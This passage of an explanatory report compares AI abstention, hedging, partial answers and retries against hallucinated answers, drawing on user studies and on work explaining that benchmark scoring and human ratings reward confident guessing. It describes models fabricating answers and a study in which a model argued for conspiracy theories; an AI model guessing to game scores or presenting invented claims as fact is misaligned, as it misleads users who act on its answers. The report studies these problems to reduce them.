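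Participants' answers afterwards support some caution here. When asked whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none at all, they averaged 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. They averaged 4.12 on the statement that it is more ethical for an AI to decline than to risk giving false information. That would be strong agreement, but the paper marks the item as reverse-coded and doesn't make clear whether a high score means agreement or disagreement.

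Participants disliked individual abstentions, but they didn't rate the system as a whole much lower because of them. At the end of the session, they rated the system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and on whether they intended to use it in future. The system that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, and the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). An operator who looks only at ratings of individual responses might therefore overestimate how much abstaining harms the assistant's reputation. However, a session took about 17 minutes, too short to show whether people would keep using an assistant that abstains.

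### Does a reason help?

When there were two abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Even 1.91 is more than a point below the score for a false answer. Across all 18 responses, Nahar and colleagues found that the group with two explained abstentions was still slightly less satisfied on average than the group with no abstentions (3.21 against 3.38).

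One explanation is that giving a reason excuses an occasional abstention but not frequent ones. Another is repetition. With two abstentions, each participant saw each of the two reasons once, and with four, they saw each twice. A stock phrase about conflicting information may have sounded less sincere the second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers never varied the reasons. A real assistant could say which sources conflict or which document is missing, and users might not tire of that as quickly.

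Four abstentions in 18 questions is a rate of 22%, which is lower than strict filtering requires. In the SimpleQA test by Obeso and colleagues, the system left about 81% of questions unanswered. If it is already doubtful that a stock reason for not answering helps at 22%, an operator can't count on it to help at 81%.

Explaining the abstentions did improve attitudes, though. After the session, participants who had seen explanations viewed AI systems that decline to answer about a third of a point less negatively than those who had not. The effect was about the same whether they had seen two abstentions or four.

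Earlier studies, which cover several kinds of declining, also found that people prefer an explanation to a bare "no". In 2024 Wester and colleagues studied how people perceive different ways of denying a request. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave some information or redirected them. The study dates from a time when chatbots declined with phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", which the researchers used as their title.

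The evidence on safety refusals is similar. In 2025 a team led by Zheng found that people reacted worse to a direct refusal without explanation than to a response that gave safe general information and left out the harmful details. Nahar and colleagues point out that people still liked full compliance best. Pasch found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower than ordinary responses. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health conversations as part of an ongoing experience, since the person may have confided a good deal before the refusal.

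These findings apply only partly to abstentions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that a safety refusal carries a moral judgement, and people may resent being judged as well as being left without an answer. An abstention such as "I found conflicting information" doesn't judge anyone. Users who get a safety refusal also often know that the model could have done what they asked, whereas after an abstention there may have been no correct answer to give. A finding that people prefer compliance therefore has no direct counterpart for abstentions, and the size of Pasch's penalty is a poor estimate of how much people penalize them.

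Some users may not be able to tell whether "I'm unable to answer that question" means that the system lacks the information or that a rule forbids it to answer. This may partly explain why the unexplained abstentions scored so badly, especially as many of the questions were harmless ones about health or money. An assistant that abstains for lack of evidence should at least say so. Otherwise the user may suspect a rule and waste time trying to get around it instead of looking for the missing evidence.

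### People who dislike uncertainty

The need for cognitive closure is how strongly someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", which participants rated from 1 to 5. They expected people with a high need for closure to mind abstentions more.

For single responses, people's need for closure made little difference to how much they preferred answers to abstentions. The gap in satisfaction was 1.96 points for people with a low need for closure (one standard deviation below the average) and 1.93 for those with a high need. Disliking a non-answer seems to be nearly universal rather than specific to impatient people.

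The difference appeared when participants judged the whole system. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points above the systems that did. Those with a low need rated it 0.24 points below them, though this could be due to chance. These opposite preferences may explain why the ratings differed so little when averaged over all participants. An operator who sees no change in average ratings after introducing abstentions could still have annoyed a sizeable group.

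The same group was also somewhat worse at noticing errors. People with a low need for closure rated correct answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.72 points for people with a high need. So although the latter would most like an assistant that always answers, giving them a version with a laxer threshold would be a bad idea. Nahar and colleagues suggest giving them more detailed explanations or clearer next steps instead. Among people with a high need for closure, those who had seen explained abstentions viewed declining about half a point less negatively, which gives the suggestion some support.

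### Abstaining at random

Participants did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes abstained. In this experiment they were right, because the abstentions replaced correct and false answers in equal numbers, as they would if the detector were guessing. Half of the answers given were false in every group, whether or not the system abstained. The result therefore need not discourage operators who hope that an honest "I don't know" will earn trust for the other answers.

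People might still notice the difference if an assistant abstained mainly when it would have been wrong, but they would probably need feedback to do so. Li and Steyvers gave their participants feedback after every round, while Nahar's participants got none.

A better detector would hardly have improved the satisfaction scores, however. Suppose that a perfect detector had replaced two of the nine false answers with explained abstentions and left all nine correct answers in place. If each type of response kept its rating, average satisfaction would have been

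(9 × 3.78 + 7 × 2.97 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.26

Satisfaction with single responses was 3.21 when the assistant abstained at random and 3.38 when it never abstained. By this measure, a perfect detector is barely distinguishable from a useless one, and both are worse than no detector. Satisfaction with single responses is therefore a nearly worthless test of whether a detector works.

The share of false answers is also unrealistically high for a good assistant. With a more accurate model, more of the withheld answers would be correct, and replacing a correct answer with an explained abstention loses 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

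The choice of questions may have made abstentions look worse than they would elsewhere. The researchers left out obscure topics, so participants watched an AI fail to say whether tap water is safe to drink or what happens if you swallow gum. An assistant looks incompetent when it can't answer such questions, but it may look careful when it can't find the dose of a rare drug for a newborn. The experiment provides no evidence on that second case.

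### Where an error hurts

None of the participants had asked the questions, needed the answers or stood to lose anything. A nurse asking about a dose should be less tolerant of a false answer, because it could injure a patient, but would also be more annoyed by no answer when the patient is waiting. It isn't obvious whether ratings would fall further for false answers or for unanswered questions.

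Harvey found that hallucinations strongly influence which drafts lawyers prefer. Lawyers have a professional reason to care about errors and the training to spot many of them, so the finding suggests that people mark down false statements when they recognise them and know the harm they can do. It is weaker evidence about members of the public who ask about a benefit, because they have just as much to lose but often can't spot the error.

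Nahar and colleagues write that user dissatisfaction alone does not justify relaxing a system's policy on abstaining, and that clinical and legal systems may need to prioritize abstaining when evidence is thin. Their study could not settle the matter, because participants only rated the responses they read and did not go on to use them.

### Acting on a wrong answer

The value of an abstention looks different in studies that measure decisions, because someone who gets no answer can still use their own judgement. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments with 3,132 people in which Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested how wrong advice affects that judgement. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*.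 With advice from a consistently wrong AI, they answered correctly only a third as often but were more than twice as confident.

An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, but it allows a direct comparison between wrong answers and no answers, which satisfaction ratings leave out. If the AI had abstained on those questions, people would have relied on their own guesses, which were right three times as often. They would also have been less confident, and so perhaps more willing to check.

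People do not reliably reject bad advice when it is mixed with good advice. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports on experiments in which participants could consult ChatGPT on reasoning and knowledge questions if they wished, and more than half did. In one experiment with 359 participants, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The difference shows that they had some ability to tell the two apart, but far too little to keep them from following most of the wrong advice. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

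Invented answers can have the same effect when the honest response would have been to abstain. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which people questioned an AI-generated persona, a fictional character with a limited set of background facts. The persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it lacked the information to answer, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. A high trust score in a user survey is therefore a good sign only if the assistant is seldom wrong.

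Some of this trust comes from style. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found people more likely to believe misinformation from a more conversational chatbot, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". The conversational manner weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgement, but access to a verification tool made them more sceptical again. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a related mistake, in which readers take plausible language for truth because they are used to trusting fluency.

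A stock abstention is short and doesn't sound confident. In the PRISM data, longer responses got higher scores. Nahar's participants guessed that the system was about 30% confident when it abstained and far more confident when it gave a false answer. An assistant that writes a fluent paragraph of invented detail is therefore likely to make a better impression than one that admits it has found nothing.

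Being misled can improve people's opinion of an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it could move beliefs in either direction. People whose model had argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model had argued against it. The deception was deliberate, unlike a hallucination, but in both cases the person giving the rating sees a persuasive text and no sign that it is false.

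In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the effect on belief, which is some evidence that the damage need not be permanent if someone delivers the correction. Researchers can correct every participant at the end of a study, but in ordinary use the operator often doesn't know which answers were false, and a detector that missed a hallucination can't help to find it afterwards.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that people who are skilled at using AI push back and refine the output until they get what they need, while less skilled users tend to accept what they are given. The study wasn't about abstentions, but its results suggest that a skilled user who gets one will often rephrase the question or supply a document. A less skilled user may give up, and is also less likely to challenge a false answer. Nahar's participants had no way to reply, and abstentions might get better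 ratings when they lead to a useful exchange.

### What the conflict consists of

People can consistently ask for accuracy and mark down abstentions, because they want correct answers. In Nahar's experiment, correct answers got the highest ratings in every group. An assistant that knew more would satisfy both the wish for accuracy and the wish for an answer. These wishes conflict on questions the assistant would get wrong, where it can only give a wrong answer or abstain, and the user wants neither.

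User ratings are a biased way to choose between an abstention and an answer that may be false. Users see immediately that an abstention leaves their question unanswered, and they mark it down. A false answer looks like help, and they mark it down only if they notice the error before rating it. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed had no reason to complain when he read the answer, and he might well have rated it highly if the airline had asked him at the end of the chat. If the chatbot had said that it wasn't sure and sent him to the airline's staff, he might have given it a worse rating but kept his money. The same bias gets into training when developers use such ratings to teach models which responses people prefer.

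A rough calculation shows what share of errors people would have to discover before they rated abstentions higher than false answers. Suppose that when people discover an error, they change their rating of that answer to 1, the lowest possible. With rare abstentions that include a reason, false answers are first rated 2.99 on average and abstentions 1.91. False answers would get the lower average rating only if people discovered more than 54% of the errors. With frequent abstentions, the figure is 80%, and with unexplained ones it is nearly 90%.

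Invented citations in court filings might come to light that often, but wrong answers about benefits probably would not.

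## What can a system do instead of staying silent?

When a detector flags an answer, an assistant can still show it with a warning, link to a source, leave out the doubtful claim, search again or pass the question to a person. These options keep some correct answers that blocking would remove, but most let more errors reach the reader than blocking does. Warnings and links help only readers who act on them, and many don't. In one comparison, leaving out false claims worked better than highlighting them, but the test assumed a perfect detector.

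### Confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied "factuality indicators", signs that help a reader decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer. They interviewed eight American AI users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot showed a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons or no indicator. The researchers showed high and low confidence equally often on right and wrong answers.

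Confidence labels changed people's first impressions only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so they were about as sensitive to an arbitrary label as to whether the answer was true. A label could help readers who can't judge an answer themselves if it is reliable, but it would mislead them just as easily if it isn't.

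The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The answer's correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a measurable one. This is only weak evidence against labels, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether the answer is right. But it suggests that a label won't protect an assistant's reputation once users discover its errors.

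A more practical problem is that the people interviewed disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed a very confident chatbot had already "double-checked" its answer, and someone who believes that has little reason to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. A label such as "No source found for this dose" would be less ambiguous and would show the reader what to look up.

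Participants trusted medical answers less than the others, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that labels may work less well for health questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics. Participants didn't have to make any decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a label would stop someone from acting on a wrong dose.

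### Doubt in words

An assistant can also give an answer and say that it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt. A fourth group had no AI, and all four groups could search the web.

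| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person phrase made a statistically significant difference. It made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. Abstentions similarly annoy people even when they prevent errors.

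The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people rely less on a poor adviser. When an answer began with "I'm not sure", people said they had searched the internet themselves 34% of the time, compared with 23%. With an AI that was right 98% of the time, random doubt would mostly steer people away from correct answers. An operator should therefore express doubt only when the detector raises an alarm, and the benefit then depends on the detector's precision.

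A system can hedge an answer instead of withholding it, but how much people rely on the answer depends heavily on the wording of the hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I would say it's" and 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a phrase that reduces reliance to 4% has almost the same effect as withholding the answer. If a detector wrongly flags a correct answer and the system adds that phrase, nearly everyone will ignore the answer.

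### Highlighting

A system can highlight the doubtful part of an answer. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, highlights from a very accurate detector helped people answer questions about company documents. Other experiments have had less encouraging results.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. None of these groups was more accurate than a group that saw no uncertainty information. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73% against 67%). Those who saw a score for each step opened links on fewer questions (32% against 56%) and searched the web less (25% against 34%).

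One explanation is that people took unshaded words or low uncertainty scores as a sign that the text was safe. The scores came from the model's token probabilities and its stated confidence, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Highlights can also make people too cautious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested them on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, highlighting uncertain parts made people follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Such results may not apply to other tasks, according to the study.

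In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), people preferred answers with every phrase coloured by its factuality score, and found them easier to check. The scores also raised their trust, which is good only if the scores are accurate, so users' preferences aren't enough to choose a design.

*HoT* (2025) describes answers that highlight the facts they take from the question, and warns that the highlights may lead readers to accept wrong answers. To test a possible remedy, a second model rated its confidence in each highlight so that the software could show doubtful ones more faintly. The second model gave low confidence to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it gave high confidence to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of them would still look well supported.

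### How often people open the sources

Readers can check a claim by following a link, but they rarely do so in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on one of the sources it cited in about 1% of visits. The study counted only clicks on the first three sources, and many of the searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

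People open more links when they have a medical question to answer, but fewer than they report. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but they opened a link for only about a third. Some may have read only the list of links. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title agreed with it. An operator who wants to know whether users check sources should therefore count clicks rather than ask users.

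Long lists of sources make checking harder. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries on medical questions cited 8.5 sources on average when they cited any. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted an average of 44 citations per answer to questions about psychiatric medication, though a few ChatGPT answers with very long lists raised the average. At a minute per citation, a nurse would need most of an hour to check 44 of them. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted a short excerpt of the supporting passage next to the claim.

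Many answers sound as if they have a source but don't show one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, though the saved records may have lost some links. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, so people are more willing to question a chatbot than one would infer from the click figures.

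A citation can also make a false answer more convincing. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Before an assistant shows a link next to a doubtful claim, it should check that the linked passage supports the claim.

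### Tools for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in checking tool helps. All 477 participants got false information from an AI health assistant, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had a button they could press to check the evidence, some had to press the button before continuing, and some had no tool. According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did.

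An optional button therefore leaves most people with their first impression. A compulsory one reaches everyone, but if it came with every answer, people would probably start pressing it without reading. It makes more sense to require a check only when the detector has flagged an answer that could do serious harm. The assistant in this experiment was always wrong, so more scepticism was always an improvement, and the results can't show whether the tool would also reassure people about a correct answer.

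Access to evidence doesn't always stop people from following wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could consult any other source, but some still accepted its errors. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself. A link is therefore least useful to people who don't check, although they need it most. People who consulted a second AI tended to answer more accurately, but those who searched the web did not.

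### Partial answers

A partial answer gives the claims that have good support, drops the doubtful ones or makes them vaguer, and says what is missing. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared this approach with highlighting. Their method for making claims vaguer has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts, each with a label for high or low factuality.
2. A model rewrites each low-factuality fact in vaguer terms. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" becomes "moving to another country in the 1950s".
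3. The model combines the vaguer facts with the high-factuality ones.

The simpler version deletes the false claims and marks each gap with "[..]". Do and Geyer showed short AI-written biographies to 148 employees of their company. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were false. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia page to check.

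| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| False claims made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 | 3.43 |

People made significantly better judgements when false claims were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted, and they trusted the AI more. The differences in completeness could be due to chance. A visible gap in an answer, unlike a full abstention, didn't seem to bother people much.

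However, the test strongly favoured partial answers because human annotators had decided which facts were false, so there were no false alarms or misses. Participants could do well by accepting whatever appeared in the text and rejecting everything else. With a real detector, this strategy would lead them to reject some true statements and accept some false ones.

Suppose the detector from the earlier examples, with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, checks an answer with 18 true claims and two false ones, and that its mistakes are independent. Removing every flagged claim would leave about 16 true claims and 0.6 false ones on average. A system that blocked the whole answer after a single flag would block almost 99% of such answers. Partial answers therefore avoid most of the damage that false alarms do to long answers. But there is a 51% chance that at least one false claim survives,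 in a text that seems to have passed a check.

Removing a claim can also make the remaining text misleading. Labetalol, the blood-pressure drug in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, can be dangerous for people with asthma. If a detector wrongly flagged a warning about this and the software removed it, every remaining sentence might be true, but the advice would be unsafe. The software should therefore either keep a dose, its units, the patients it applies to and any exceptions together, or remove them all.

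### Four ways to answer one question

In that experiment, the correct answer gave a starting dose of labetalol of 100 mg, rising to between 200 and 400 mg for maintenance, with both doses taken twice a day. The researchers multiplied both doses by five to create the false version. Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts an answer with the correct starting dose but the false maintenance dose of 1,000–2,000 mg twice daily, and its detector flags only the maintenance dose.

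| Response | What the nurse reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Both doses | She may act on a fivefold overdose |
| Block | "I don't know" | She looks up both doses |
| Warning | Both doses, with "No source found" beside the second | She is safe if she checks the second dose |
| Partial answer | The starting dose, and "I could not confirm the maintenance dose. Please check the formulary." | She looks up one dose |

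The partial answer is best here. The nurse gets the part that the detector didn't flag, knows what to look up, and never sees the wrong number. A warning leaves the number on the screen, and people tend to hold on to the first information they see. If the flag were a false alarm, the nurse would have to look up a number that the full answer would have given her.

Making the doubtful claim vaguer is less useful for a dose than for a biography. "The dose then increases" is true, but a nurse can't act on it. A standard disclaimer doesn't help anyone tell a correct dose from a wrong one. In the experiment, both the correct answer and the fivefold overdose ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional.

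The partial answer would be worse than a block if the detector removed the correct starting dose and missed the false maintenance dose, because the nurse would then see only the overdose. A hospital could avoid this by showing only doses that the assistant has found in the formulary, instead of every dose the detector fails to flag.

### Searching again

The system can also look for more documents and write a second draft. In the earlier example of 100 questions, blocking flagged answers withholds nine correct drafts and seven wrong ones. The table shows what happens if the system tries those 16 questions once more and the detector judges each new draft independently.

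| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 81 | 3 | 16 |
| Second drafts are wrong 10% of the time | 94 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Second drafts repeat the same facts in new words | 89 | 5 | 6 |

In the second row, the new search works well, and the system recovers 13 correct answers while letting through only 0.5 more wrong ones. In the third, the model has no new information, but the detector checks its seven wrong answers again and may miss some this time. The system gains about eight correct answers and lets through two more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a missing one, a second attempt is worse than blocking the answer.

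The result therefore depends on whether the search finds better evidence, which it often may not. *The Decision to Verify* cites evidence that chatbots still give incorrect answers after searching the web. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that search a database before answering, and these tools also hallucinated.

A second attempt can also spoil a correct draft, and in this example more than half of the flagged drafts are correct. An operator should check a sample of retries and count the errors that the second draft corrected and those it introduced. The user also has to wait for another search, draft and check, which may be acceptable for someone who needs a contract summary but not for a nurse at a bedside.

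### Handing over to a person

A person can catch errors that software misses, but this takes staff time. If a public service handled 10,000 questions a day and its detector flagged 16% of them, staff would have 1,600 to answer. At five minutes each, that is 133 hours of work a day, or about 17 full-time staff. A service that closes at night would also need something to tell people who can't wait until morning.

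Showing the reviewer the AI's draft may do more harm than good. In the earlier example with a 10% base rate, nearly half of the flagged claims are false, which is close to the error rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was wrong exactly half the time. People who saw its answers got 64% of the questions right and took 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 74% and 1.6 minutes for people without AI. They reported relying on their own internet search for only 19% of the questions, while people without AI did so for 93%.

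The participants were members of the public, and a pharmacist would know more about doses. But professionals also approve drafts too readily. Physicians, for example, missed most of the errors planted in AI-written messages to patients. It is safer to give reviewers the question and the sources first, and to show them the draft only after they have written their own answer. The hospital would lose the time the draft was supposed to save, but only on the flagged questions. The hospital should also limit the false alarms it sends to reviewers, to avoid alarm fatigue.

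### Thresholds that vary with the stakes

A system can treat questions differently depending on the topic. Under the cost rule, the threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and users also care more about knowing when an AI is unsure on some topics than on others. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of people said it was important to know when an AI isn't confident about health advice, and 77% said so about legal matters, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for games and entertainment. An assistant could give a partial answer to a flagged question about a dose, but only add a short warning to its answer to one about a recipe.

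The main objection is that the system may misjudge the stakes, missing some high-stakes questions and wrongly flagging some ordinary ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are high-stakes, and that the system recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would apply the lenient threshold to five high-stakes questions, but also to 855 ordinary questions that would otherwise face an unnecessarily strict one.

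Those five questions are likely to be ones that look harmless. A wrong answer about a form's closing date, for example, could make someone lose a benefit. The same question can also have different stakes depending on who asks it. A student revising for an exam and a nurse about to treat a patient might both ask for the usual dose of labetalol. An operator can limit the damage by using the strict threshold unless a question is clearly harmless, and a hospital could use that threshold for every question.

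Users could also choose the threshold themselves. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw shaded words could set how uncertain a word had to be before the software shaded it. This group was no more accurate than people without shading, but the experiment didn't test the effect of the setting separately.

Leaving the choice entirely to users is risky. People who already trust chatbots check them less, so they might choose the most lenient setting. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, the people who most wanted definite answers were worse at noticing false ones. A user's choice can also harm someone else, as when a nurse chooses the setting and a patient gets the wrong dose. An operator could let users make the system stricter than the default, but not more lenient.

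## Why do assistants guess, and can training and scoring change that?

Warnings, partial answers and second attempts deal with a doubtful answer after the model has written it. Fewer answers would need this treatment if the model declined questions it was likely to get wrong. Many models guess instead, partly because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know", and perhaps also because human raters mark down expressions of doubt. Developers can train a model to abstain more often, and a prompt that offers a reward for abstaining has some effect. Telling models that mistakes have serious consequences has had almost no effect.

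### Why guessing wins on most tests

In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues set out to explain why hallucinations persist despite training meant to remove them. (*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.) They start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after this stage, the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the wrong season.

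Later training could in principle fix this by teaching the model to abstain. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to abstain because of how developers score them.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a probability *p* of being right is therefore worth *p* points on average, so even a wild guess is at least as good as abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while the model that guesses ranks higher because, on average, it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers that aren't penalized.

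Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations should get 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with hallucinations. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for declining. One exception is Artificial Analysis' net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

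The survey shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how strongly it affects any particular model. Developers can resist it. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

### A stated confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to add an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an average score of

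*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the target, *t*. For a target of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. On average, an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point, one with a 90% chance gains nothing, and one with an 80% chance loses a point.

The table applies different targets to the two models from the earlier example.

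| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Average score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. This formula is the cost rule for detectors in another form. With a 90% target, a wrong answer counts as nine times as bad as withholding a correct one. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing.

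Several hallucination tests already penalised errors, but most didn't tell the model how large the penalty was. The heavier the penalty, the less often a model should answer when unsure, so no imperfect model can do best under both heavy and light penalties unless it's told which applies. With a stated confidence target, one model could do well at every level by adjusting how often it answers. A hospital could then set the target at 90% and a quiz app's developer could set it at 50%, using the same model. Kalai and colleagues also want the targets in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if it conflicts with all the others.

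The scheme is crude in some ways, as they acknowledge. It treats all errors alike, so a slightly wrong date is penalized as heavily as a fivefold overdose. It also suits short answers better than long ones, which can contain one false claim among twenty true ones. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the need for the scheme, because under ordinary scoring, when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

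### What human ratings reward

Developers also train assistants on people's preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike abstentions as much as the participants in Nahar's experiment did, this training could teach assistants to guess. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this happens, and that assistants keep guessing because raters reward whatever looks like knowledge.

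The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the responses that human raters had chosen and rejected in existing training data. The raters were biased against expressions of doubt, but they did not favor emphatic certainty, and plain text won slightly more often than emphatic text. Reward models had the same bias against doubt. The study also found that models trained on such preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt, while models without this training did the opposite. Raters and reward models with this bias would therefore mark down an honest "I'm not sure" for its style, but not a plainly worded wrong answer.

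*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models more directly by adding a confidence score to the end of each response. They tended to favour responses with high confidence scores. Developers rarely publish their reward models, and neither study shows how those of late 2026 behave.

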